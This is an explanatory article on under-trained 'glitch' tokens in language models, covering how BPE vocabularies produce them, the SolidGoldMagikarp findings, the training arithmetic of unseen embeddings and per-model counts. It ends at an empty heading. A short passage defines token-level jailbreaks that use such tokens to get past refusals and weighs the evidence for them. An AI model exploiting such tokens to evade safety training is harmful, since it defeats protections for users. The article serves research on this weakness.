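# Under-trained tokens as a cause of hallucination and jailbreaks in language models

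## Tokens, embeddings and what is claimed about them

An under-trained token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that appeared so rarely in the training text that the model learned almost nothing about it. Such tokens became widely known in February 2023, when two researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat certain short strings, including the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp. Other researchers have since attributed false output to under-trained tokens and warned that attackers could use them to get harmful answers from models that normally refuse. Both claims depend on how a model takes in text.

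### From text to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letter by letter. Tokens can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed list and passes the model the number of each one. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's tokenizer library, shows the sentence "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The space before a word is normally part of the token.

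The usual way to draw up the list is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the two neighbours that occur together most often, joins them into a new entry, and repeats this until the list is as long as the developers want. Take a text that contains the word "on" three times, the word "one" twice and the username "xqz" four times:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New entry |
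|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + n | 5 | on |
| 2 | x + q (a tie with q + z; the earlier pair wins) | 4 | xq |
| 3 | xq + z | 4 | xqz |

After three merges the list holds the six original letters plus "on", "xq" and "xqz". To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the same order, which turns "one" into "on" and "e" but leaves "xqz" in one piece. The procedure only counts repetitions, so a meaningless name can have its own entry when an ordinary English word does not. The fragment "xq" also stays on the list, although the tokenizer will hardly ever produce it, because "xq" is always followed by "z" in this text and the third merge joins them.

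GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a list of 50,257 tokens, and the GPT-3 models use the same one.

### Embeddings

A token's number is only an index into a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. The row is the token's input embedding, a list of numbers that starts out more or less random and that training adjusts. In the smallest GPT-2, each row has 768 numbers, so the table has about 38.6 million. When the model receives token 43453, it looks up row 43453 and calculates with that row. It does not receive the token's spelling, so if the row holds nothing useful, the model can use only the surrounding text.

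A model uses a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, to score every token as a candidate for the next position. Some models, including GPT-2, have "tied" embeddings, meaning they use one table for both input and output.

Training tends to move tokens with related meanings close together, but only if they appear in the training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, a study of vocabularies across many openly downloadable models, Land and Bartolo (2024) point out that developers typically build the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller dataset. Ideally, the smaller dataset resembles the larger one. But if someone built the toy vocabulary above and then trained a model on text with every line containing "xqz" filtered out, the row for "xqz" would exist and no training example would use it.

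A comparison in the same study suggests that this happens in practice. Land and Bartolo found very few under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX, whose developers built its tokenizer from The Pile, the dataset they also trained the model on. They found far more in GPT-J, which uses the GPT-2 tokenizer, and in OLMo, which uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, so the problem is not specific to one tokenizer. These models differ in other respects too, and Land and Bartolo say only that the match between tokenizer and training data is "likely in part" the reason for GPT-NeoX's low count.

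A vocabulary can also acquire rare tokens without any mismatch, as it did with "xq". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (Lao Mein, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the GPT-2 token " practition" this way. The words " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens, so " practition" appears only in misspellings, broken lines and unusual words such as "practitioning". Lao Mein found 13 examples in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, with short pieces before the longer ones that contain them. " TheNitrome" is number 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090, which suggests that the shorter string hardly occurred outside the longer one.

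### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across rare tokens by accident at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, while developing a method to find the prompt that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen output. According to *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), they sorted the token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each, expecting a word typical of the cluster. Over many runs, the same few strings kept appearing, with no connection to the clusters they were supposed to represent: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint".

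Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the embeddings nearest to zero. Many of them were instead unusually close to the average of all embeddings. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is about 0.06 from that average, while the mean distance for the whole vocabulary is about 1.0. This pattern doesn't hold in every model. Their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), reports that in the largest GPT-2 the odd tokens are among the farthest from the average. One explanation they offer is that the embeddings stayed near their starting values, which may differ from model to model.

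A web search for the strings found little, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to repeat each string, using twelve slightly different wordings of the request. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, but often it did not. Some replies were evasions such as "I can't hear you." Others contained a different word. The model repeated "DevOnline" as "dog" and " guiIcon" as "idiosyncrasy". It replied to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." It also spelled out, letter by letter, words that nobody had mentioned.

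Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens with such prompts. Automatic matching cleared all but a few thousand, and a further round with ChatGPT left 374 that the models had trouble repeating. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly word endings that seldom stand alone. ChatGPT completed "ysics" to "physics" and "bsite" to "website", for example. The division between the groups was a judgement call, and the weird list soon grew to 141.

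For GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have no training in following instructions, they used another test. The prompt showed three examples of a string followed by its exact copy and then gave a fourth string to copy. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* gives the number of correct copies:

| Model | Anomalous tokens (of 85) | English words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
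| GPT-2 XL | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

The last column is the most informative. A random string of letters and digits is at least as unfamiliar as "SolidGoldMagikarp", but the tokenizer will usually break it into short pieces that appeared often in the model's training data. The strangeness of the text therefore cannot explain the failures. Some of the gap may come from selection, since Rumbelow and Watkins drew their list partly from strings that other models had failed on. GPT-2 XL still copied half of the strings on that list.

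### Where the strings came from

A third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (Watkins and Rumbelow, 2023), examines how these strings entered the vocabulary. Several are the names of users of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards by posting one number after another. They include SolidGoldMagikarp and davidjl123, whose name entered the vocabulary without its digits. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* reports that davidjl123 made 163,477 posts there. Ten tokens come from files of the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, and others from Minecraft logs. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and its related tokens come from the product pages of an online shop.

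A group of these tokens comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three of them seem to come from a promotion with the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, since they are nested pieces of the Japanese rendering of "thirty-one", the chain's number of flavours. Nobody could trace the origin of the token "?????-?????-".

These sources all contain the kind of repetition that BPE turns into tokens and that someone preparing clean training text might well discard. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed, as a "possible, partial explanation", that the tokenizer's text included such pages but the more carefully curated training text did not, so the model "doesn't know what to do" with the tokens. Lao Mein doubts that anyone excluded most of the glitch tokens from training and considers leftovers from the merging process a more important cause. All three accept that most of the tokens are rare, but they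 disagree about why.

### What OpenAI changed

On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared, from the outside, to have patched ChatGPT. The GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to developers still malfunctioned in the same way.

The patch may plausibly have been a change of vocabulary, although the posts do not establish this. OpenAI's tiktoken guide shows that the GPT-3 models used GPT-2's vocabulary, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 use a newer one. A string that was a single rare token in the old vocabulary may split into several common tokens in the new one, which would remove the problem for that string without changing how the model treats rare tokens. The problem remained for at least one string, as Willison reports that GPT-4 turned " davidjl" into "jndl" or "JDL".

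OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models, including davinci-instruct-beta, on 4 January 2024. Its announcement, *GPT-4 API general availability*, gives computing capacity and a shift to chat-based models as the reasons and does not mention glitch tokens. Watkins (2024), in *' petertodd''s last stand*, asked the company to keep some access open for research. Outsiders can no longer rerun the prompts that produced the most bizarre replies, but anyone can still repeat the tests on GPT-2 and GPT-J.

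### The argument in four steps

The case against under-trained tokens, put together from these posts and later papers, runs as follows.

1. Some tokens in a model's vocabulary almost never occur in its training text.
2. The embeddings of these tokens therefore carry little information.
3. When such a token appears in the input, the model produces false output.
4. Safety training fails on such input too, so attackers can use the tokens for jailbreaks.

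Land and Bartolo make versions of all four claims. On the third, they write that such tokens can lead to "hallucination or the generation of garbled outputs". They suggest the fourth is possible because these tokens push a model outside the range of inputs it was trained on.

Evidence for one step does not establish the next. Researchers can check the first step against training data and the second against a model's weights, without examining its output. The third step concerns the model's behaviour, where "hallucination" refers to two different failures.

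Rumbelow and Watkins use "hallucinatory completions" for cases in which a model is asked to repeat a word from the prompt and outputs a different one. These completions are input-conflicting, meaning that they contradict the text the model was given. A factual hallucination is a fluent statement that is false about the world, such as an invented court case or a wrong date of birth. Most public worry about hallucination concerns the factual kind, but the 2023 experiments tested repetition and so measured input-conflicting output.

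A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp II* asked text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp" and received "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide" and similar words. These are good associations for "distribute", so the model had misread the token but reasoned soundly from the misreading. Misreading a name could lead a model to make a false statement about a person, but that factual error would result from a reading error and occur only on the rare occasions when the name appears. It would not explain why models invent facts in reply to questions made up of common words.

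The same commenter's result for " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, complicates the second step. Rumbelow and Watkins included this token in their list of weird tokens, yet the model associated it with "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin". The embedding evidently contained some information about the string, even though the model had trouble repeating it.

Cases like this are a reason to distinguish under-trained tokens from glitch tokens. The LessWrong entry *Glitch Tokens*, by Raemon and CronoDAS, defines glitch tokens by their behaviour, as tokens that "cause anomalous output". Land and Bartolo instead describe them as tokens that are nearly or entirely absent from training. Including absence from training in the definition makes the third step hard to test, because it excludes common tokens that cause anomalous output. Such tokens do seem to exist. For the *Glitch Token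 Catalog*, Lao Mein looked up the known glitch tokens in OpenWebText and found most of them rare or missing, but ".[" occurred in 20,604 of the 20,610 files. Lao Mein's explanation is that a token's usefulness for predicting the text around it matters as well as its frequency.

Whether a token is under-trained depends on the model as well as the string. Land and Bartolo's tests confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J but not in the GPT-2 models, which use the same vocabulary.

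The fourth step needs its own evidence. After a model's main training, developers usually give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse. A token-level attack is a jailbreak that works through the choice of particular tokens rather than through persuasion or a story. The insults from davinci-instruct-beta were not jailbreaks by this definition, because nobody had asked for anything harmful and there was no refusal to prevent. To succeed, a token-level attack must disrupt the model enough to prevent a refusal, but not so much that the model can no longer interpret the harmful request and answer it. If the model interprets a request for bomb-making instructions as the word "distribute", for example, it has made an error, but the attacker does not get the instructions.

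## Theory: what training does to a token it never sees

If a token almost never occurs in the training text, its embedding should carry little information. This second step of the argument follows largely from the arithmetic of training, most clearly for a token that never occurs at all.

At each training step, a model reads a batch of text and gives every vocabulary entry a probability of coming next. The loss grows as the model gives less probability to the tokens that came next in the text. For each number in the model, the gradient measures how much the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The optimizer then moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets how far it moves.

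### The input embedding

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, showed that on the input side, the gradient for a token's row of the embedding table is exactly zero if the token is not in the input. The model never looks up that row, so changing it would not change the loss. Press and Wolf studied an older kind of network, but the result holds for any model that looks up its input in a table, including Transformers, the design behind most current language models.

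A row with no gradient can still change, because many developers use weight decay, which pulls all the numbers in a model towards zero to keep them from growing too large. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, multiplies each number by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where λ is the strength of the decay. After T steps, an unseen row has this fraction of its starting length left:

(1 − ηλ)^T

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the length:

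| Steps (T) | Share of starting length left |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻¹³ |

The table assumes a constant learning rate, but developers usually raise the rate briefly at the start and then lower it. The shrinkage depends on the sum of the rates over the run, so if the rate fell in a straight line from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, about 22% of the length would remain instead of 5%.

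Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked the formula against OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with public training data. They found 251 input rows with a length below 10⁻⁶. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, while every token that did occur had a row between 0.11 and 0.60 long. The sample is less than 0.01% of the full data, so the 251 tokens could still occur elsewhere in it. The row lengths are better evidence that they were absent, because 250 of the 251 were between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², about what the model's learning-rate schedule predicts for rows that never received a gradient. If the tokens had appeared occasionally at different times, the lengths would have varied much more.

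*In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes an attempt to train only the rows of newly added tokens by setting the gradients of all the old rows to zero. The old rows still drifted by about 4% over 8,000 steps, because weight decay shrinks weights even when their gradient is zero.

However, some unseen rows do not shrink. Land and Bartolo report that GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply weight decay only to weights used in the current step, and that the first version of OLMo applied none to its embeddings. In these models, an unseen row keeps its random starting value. A shrunken row is no more informative, because decay multiplies every entry by the same factor and so preserves the row's random direction. In both cases, training has not connected the row to the string it represents.

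The result is less clear-cut for tokens that are rare but not absent. At the constant rate used above, a row loses half its length after about 23,000 steps without a gradient. With four million tokens per batch, those steps would cover about 92 billion tokens. Decay therefore shrinks a row to almost nothing only when the token is almost entirely missing from the training data.

*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports measurements that fit this estimate. In Qwen3.8-27B, tokens that made up about one in 180 million of the study's sample text had a median row length of 0.78, compared with 1.11 for much more common tokens. Thirteen byte values cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding, so they never appear in correctly encoded training text. In all four models examined, their rows were far shorter than those of trained tokens. But length is only a rough guide to a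 row's quality, since a token seen a handful of times may have a row of normal length but a poorly learned direction.

### The output embedding

Unseen tokens do receive gradients on the output side, at every step. After reading some text, the model has computed a hidden state h, a vector that summarises what it needs to predict the next token. It scores each token k by multiplying h with that token's output embedding eₖ, entry by entry, and adding up the results, written eₖ·h. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

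pₖ = exp(eₖ·h) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ·h)

If the correct next token is t, the loss is −log pₜ, which equals

−eₜ·h + log Σⱼ exp(eⱼ·h)

For an incorrect token k, eₖ appears only in the second term. Differentiating that term gives the gradient pₖh, the token's probability times the hidden state. For the correct token, the gradient is (pₜ − 1)h, which has the opposite sign. Gradient descent subtracts these gradients, so each update moves the correct token's embedding towards h and all the others away from it.

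A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct answer, so every update moves its embedding away from the current hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 1), the learning rate is 0.1, and two unseen tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02. A plain gradient step changes their embeddings by (−0.003, −0.001) and (−0.006, −0.002). The second moves twice as far, but in the same direction. Because hidden states have a shared component, these movements add up over many steps, and unseen tokens drift in a common direction, away from the average hidden state. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu described this in 2021 as the "common enemy effect".

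Their account does not cover how far the embeddings move. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that the gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary, since the push on the correct token balances the pushes on all the others. With plain gradient descent, the average output embedding would therefore stay where it started, and a token with a tiny probability would hardly move. But Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the usual size of that parameter's gradients. A rare token's gradients are usually small, so Adam scales them up, and the average embedding shifts.

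To test this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models with a modified Adam that uses the same scaling for every token. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the average of all the embeddings was 82% as long as a typical single embedding under ordinary Adam, but 3% as long under the modified Adam. Earlier experiments in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) also suggest that rare tokens cause the shift, because freezing their embeddings reduced it across the whole vocabulary.

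A shift shared by the entire vocabulary would not change the model's predictions, because it would add the same amount to every score and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Unseen tokens, however, move relative to the others. Land and Bartolo suggest that the common direction lets the model give strongly negative scores to tokens that are never correct, although they call this a working hypothesis. They use the common direction to detect under-trained tokens.

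Unseen output embeddings also become more alike. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved this for gradient descent with weight decay. Take two unseen tokens i and j. Subtracting one update from the other gives

new difference = (1 − ηλ) × old difference − η × average of (pⱼ − pᵢ)h

Weight decay shrinks the old difference. The last term could enlarge it, but this term is small because two tokens with similar embeddings also have similar probabilities. Lazić and colleagues show that the embeddings move closer together whenever r²p is less than λ, where r is the maximum length of h and p is the highest probability the model gives either token.

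The condition is easy to meet. If h has 768 entries with a typical size of 1, then r² is 768, and with λ = 0.1 the token's probability must stay below about 0.00013. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens already meets the condition, because it gives each token about 0.00002.

The proof does not cover AdamW, so Lazić and colleagues trained small Transformers with that optimizer and withheld 100 tokens from the data. The withheld tokens' embeddings became far more similar to each other than the embeddings of seen tokens were to one another. This happened even without weight decay, presumably because the shared drift outweighed the random differences between the withheld tokens' initial embeddings.

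Training also lowers an unseen token's output score at every step, so a model may be unable to repeat the token even if it can read it. The model could still write the same string with shorter tokens seen in training, but only if it had learned the spelling.

### Tied embeddings

GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output embeddings. Press and Wolf showed that the gradient for a row in a tied table is the sum of the input gradient and the output gradient. For an unseen token, the input gradient is zero and the output gradient is pₖh, so the row does not shrink to zero. It takes on the common direction of the unseen output embeddings, and the model receives this same vector when the token appears in its input.

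| Unseen token | Untied embeddings | Tied embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector | Random starting value, possibly shrunk almost to zero | Same as the output vector |
| Output vector | Close to those of other unseen tokens | Close to those of other unseen tokens |

Liu and colleagues looked for input rows with a length below 10⁻⁶ in 291 openly available model repositories, counting only tokens that the tokenizer can produce. They found such rows in 67 of 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. In a sample of 979 affected tokens, 92% had an output vector at least 0.3 times as long as the model's median. This strongly supports the derivation, because most of these tokens have a near-zero input vector but an ordinary output vector.

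Tying also affects the rest of the vocabulary. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After aligning the tables mathematically, they found that the tied table had an average similarity of 0.719 to the untied model's output table and 0.525 to its input table, where 1 means identical directions. The two versions were trained on different editions of the data, which may account for part of the gap. But they also found that scaling the input gradients during training reduced the bias towards the output side, so the imbalance between the gradients is at least one cause.

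Tying remains common in smaller models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the tied models. Lopardo and colleagues note that Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings from 8 billion, and that DeepSeek-V3 and all sizes of OLMo 2 are untied. An unseen token's embedding can therefore be close to zero in a large model and full-length in a smaller model of the same family.

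This difference may help explain why Rumbelow and Watkins found the odd tokens far from the average embedding in the largest GPT-2 but close to it in GPT-J. GPT-2's embeddings are tied, so drift on the output side would move its unseen tokens away from the rest. GPT-J's are untied, and an embedding that stays short will lie near the middle of the longer ones. This explanation doesn't fit exactly, because decay alone would leave GPT-J's odd tokens nearest to zero rather than nearest to the average.

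### What follows for the model's output

If a token never occurred in training, the model cannot determine from the token's embedding which string it represents. In a tied model, which uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, the embedding may not even distinguish the token from other unseen tokens.

Lazić and colleagues tested how this convergence affects simple logic problems. In a typical problem, the model is given the rule "If A then B" and the fact A, and must decide whether B is true. The models learned to solve such problems with familiar symbols but did poorly when unseen tokens replaced A and B. If both symbols have nearly the same embedding, the rule looks like "If A then A" and the model cannot distinguish the condition from the conclusion. These were small models trained only on logic problems, but Lazić and colleagues found the same convergence among 99 reserved,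 unused tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models.

They restored the models' ability to reason with unseen tokens by training on more varied data, adding a component that makes copying easier, and either freezing the embeddings or periodically resetting them to keep them distinct. The models could then use the unseen tokens as arbitrary symbols, even though the tokens still had no learned meaning. An uninformative embedding therefore does not have to cause false output, because a model can copy a symbol it knows nothing about if the symbol is distinct and the model has learned to copy such symbols.

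The derivations also don't predict which wrong output the model will produce. They describe the row, but the output depends on how the rest of the network responds to that row, and no training example shaped this response. Nobody could have worked out from the gradients that ChatGPT would read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

They also do not settle whether context will make up for the missing information. If "xqz" were an unseen token, a model reading "She poured xqz on her cereal" could guess from the other words that it means something like milk. The other words in "Please repeat xqz" do not help at all. Repetition is therefore an especially hard test, and a model that fails it might still understand the same token in an ordinary sentence.

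The equations also give no reason to expect refusals to fail. A harmful request with one unreadable token still consists mostly of words the model can process. Whether the model refuses depends partly on whether the unreadable token interferes with how it processes those words.

### Harmless noise and wider disturbance

How much an unreadable token interferes depends on its embedding and on the design of the model. Many models rescale each vector before a layer uses it, dividing it by the square root of the sum of its average squared entry and a small constant, often 10⁻⁶. Suppose the entries of an unseen row started at a typical size of 0.02 and decayed to 5% of that, or 0.001. Their average square is then also 10⁻⁶, and rescaling brings them to about 0.7, compared with 1 for an ordinary token. The first layer therefore receives a random vector at about 70% of normal strength, even though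 the row had lost 95% of its length. In a row as short as those in OLMoE, the average square is much smaller than the constant, so the rescaled vector is still practically zero.

In a Transformer, a token with a practically zero vector acts much like a blank. Each position takes in information from earlier positions through the attention mechanism, and Liu and colleagues explain that the first layer fills the empty position with a mixture of what came before. When they shrank the embedding of a token in the middle of a text to a length of 10⁻³⁰, the gradients in Llama-3.1-8B stayed in their normal range. The exception is an unseen token at the start of a text with no start marker before it, because it has no earlier positions to draw on.

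Some newer designs, such as Mamba, replace some or all of the attention with a running summary of the text so far. Many of them multiply the summary's output by a gate computed from the current token. If the token's vector is zero, the gate is also zero, so no information from the earlier text reaches that position. The vector then stays close to zero through many layers, and during training the rescaling can multiply the gradient by up to 1,000 at each layer.

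Liu and colleagues measured gradients of around 10³⁵ in Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a model that combines the two designs. When they trained it further on Telugu text, such gradients overflowed the computer's number format and wiped out the entire update on about 20% of steps. They confirmed the cause by forcing open only the first layer's gate, which reduced the gradient from 2.1 × 10³⁵ to 6.71.

During training, one unseen token can disrupt far more than its own position. Liu and colleagues state that a model in ordinary use does not encounter the overflow, so this disruption is not evidence of hallucination.

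In Transformers, an unseen token is more likely to cause problems if its vector is full-length than if it is near zero. Unseen tokens have full-length vectors in tied models and in untied models without weight decay. Later positions can attend to such a token as they would to any other, although the model never learned how to use it. The token might have no effect, or it might distort how the model processes the surrounding words. The gradients do not determine which happens, so researchers have to examine the activations inside trained models.

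## Measurements: how many tokens are under-trained

The most reliable way to find under-trained tokens is to count how often each vocabulary entry occurs in a model's training data. Few developers publish that data, so most researchers rely on the model's weights or behaviour. Their estimates range from less than 0.1% of a vocabulary to about 20%, mostly because they define under-trained tokens differently and to a small extent because they study different models.

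### Searching the weights

Land and Bartolo first turn each token into text, tokenize that text again and check whether they get the same token back. If they don't, the token is unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces it from ordinary text. The developers of StableLM2, for example, adopted a vocabulary with entries for multi-digit numbers but made the tokenizer split numbers into single digits, so those entries are never used.

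Land and Bartolo also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character. UTF-8 stores "é" as two bytes and most Chinese characters as three, and BPE can make a token from only some of these bytes. Such tokens are hard to put into a test prompt automatically. Many of the excluded tokens are untrained. In Cohere's Command R, more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens are unreachable. But an unreachable token can't cause false output in normal use, because no text a user types will produce it.

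Next, they rank the remaining tokens by how little training their embeddings seem to have had. In untied models, they use the length of the input embedding, which is usually small for unseen tokens. In tied models, they use the common direction of unseen output embeddings. They take entries known to be unused, such as reserved ones, and average their embeddings to get a reference vector u. For each token i with embedding eᵢ, they then calculate the cosine distance:

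distance = 1 − (eᵢ·u) / (|eᵢ| |u|)

The result is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose two unused tokens have the embeddings (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1), so u is (2, 0). A token at (1.2, 0.5) has a length of 1.3, and its distance is 1 − 2.4/2.6, or about 0.08. A token at (−0.3, 0.4) has a distance of 1 + 0.6/1, or 1.6. The token at (1.2, 0.5) is the suspicious one, even though its embedding is shorter than those of the unused tokens, because the distance depends only on direction.

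Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo take the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores and test them on the model. They use three prompts designed to make repetition as easy as possible. One shows about twenty identical trials in which the output copies the input. Another is a dialogue in which each answer begins by repeating the given phrase, and the last repeats the token many times. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives to the right token at any of the three steps. If this stays below 1% on all three prompts, they count the token as confirmed under-trained.

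This is a strict test. If a model gives the right token a probability of 5%, it will usually write something else, but the test still does not count that token as under-trained.

### A check against real token counts

The Allen Institute for AI gave Land and Bartolo token counts from the training data of its OLMo v1.7 model, which let them compare the model's embeddings and behaviour with the data. The embedding scores correlated with how often tokens occurred in the data across ten orders of magnitude, so they reflect frequency for much more common tokens as well as the rarest ones.

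They also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens. The model failed on 191, and 175 of those were among the 993 tokens with the most suspicious scores. A random sample of that size, 2% of the vocabulary, would have contained about four of the failures. Five variants of the score led to between 175 and 179 confirmed tokens, so the choice of score hardly mattered. For this model, then, rarity in the data, a weak embedding and failure to repeat largely coincide.

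Scores match behaviour less closely elsewhere, and Land and Bartolo call the relationship noisy. Jamba, a model from AI21, gives its start-of-text marker a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in the repetition test, although the embeddings show that the marker was common in training. This is probably because the model reads the marker at the start of texts but never has to write it. In other cases, a model with a strong bias towards English translates a foreign word instead of repeating it.

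Embedding length is also an imperfect measure of training. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20 billion tokens of training, nearly all input embeddings in an untied OLMo-1B were still between 0.8 and 1.0 long, regardless of token frequency. Differences in length take longer to develop. Length also does not always increase with frequency. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* reports that in Qwen3.8-27B, the median length peaks at 1.11 and then falls to 1.05 for the most frequent tokens.

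*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) describes a more serious exception. Row length rises with token frequency in seven of the embedding tables it examines, but falls in those of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the shortest rows belong to frequent tokens. The paper also reports that, of 97 tokens Land and Bartolo had ranked by cosine distance and confirmed by prompting, 50 were in the shortest tenth of rows, about five times as many as expected by chance. A search limited to that tenth would have missed the other 47.

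### Counts by model

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
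| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The first four models have vocabularies of almost the same size, so their counts show how much a mismatch between tokenizer and training data matters. Pythia, like GPT-NeoX, was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer. GPT-J was trained on that dataset too, but it uses GPT-2's tokenizer and has 14 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Pythia. OLMo uses Pythia's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has 13 times as many as Pythia. GPT-2 has a third as many as GPT-J. A mismatch is the simplest explanation for all these gaps, although the models also differ in other ways.

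Vocabulary and data don't fully determine the number of under-trained tokens. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, yet the smaller one has four times as many confirmed tokens. Cohere's Command R has 306, while the larger Command R+ has only 75. In Llama 2 the larger model has more, with 32 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 20 in the 7-billion one. The figure for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because the model failed on 83% of the candidates and many more under-trained tokens are likely to lie just beyond the 2% that Land and Bartolo tested.

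All of these models date from 2019 to 2024, and their developers have since replaced most of them. Newer measurements show that the problem persists, but they do not update the 0.1–1% figure. *A Hub of Short Rows* reports 128 rows of zeros in the more recent GLM-4.7, which has 154,880 entries. In a 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues found near-zero input rows for usable tokens in about a third of untied model repositories.

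### What the tokens are

Many under-trained tokens are fragments left over from merging, like " TheNitrome" in GPT-2. Llama 2 has " gepublic", which is part of the Dutch word " gepubliceerd" ("published"). Rakuten 7B, a Japanese extension of a Mistral model, has a token for the last four characters of the five-character name of Waseda University.

Other under-trained tokens come from a single file, because BPE counts repetitions the same way whether they occur in one document or thousands. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, published the data used to build its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could look up where such tokens came from. Several are pieces of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, which is repeated in a document that illustrates the maximum length of a variable name in Java. A group of Swiss German words comes from a program containing Wordle answers sorted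 by dialect.

*From Where Words Come* (2026) sorted the under-trained tokens of three programming models by type. In StarCoder2, 44% were variable names or parts of them. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which have larger vocabularies, most were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. General models show a similar pattern. Land and Bartolo found archaic Chinese characters in Qwen, Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text, and German words spelled with the old long s in Gemma.

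Differences in text processing also leave some tokens under-trained. The main source in Mistral's models is punctuation followed by a carriage return, a control character that some systems put at the end of each line. In GPT-2, the tab character appears untrained. The Yi model has tokens such as "nConsequently", perhaps because faulty processing of the line-break code "\n" left the "n" attached to the next word. Developers also reserve empty vocabulary entries so that they can add special markers later.

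Rare entries can also come from the end of the merging process, when BPE has used up the frequent pairs. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for Indian languages, compared two versions of a small Llama model whose vocabularies shared their first 90%. The last 10% held ordinary word pieces in one version and multi-word phrases in the other. The study used a reference vector from dummy tokens that never occurred in training and found far fewer suspicious tokens in the version with phrases, so the choice of what to merge matters as well as the choice of data.

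### Detection by behaviour

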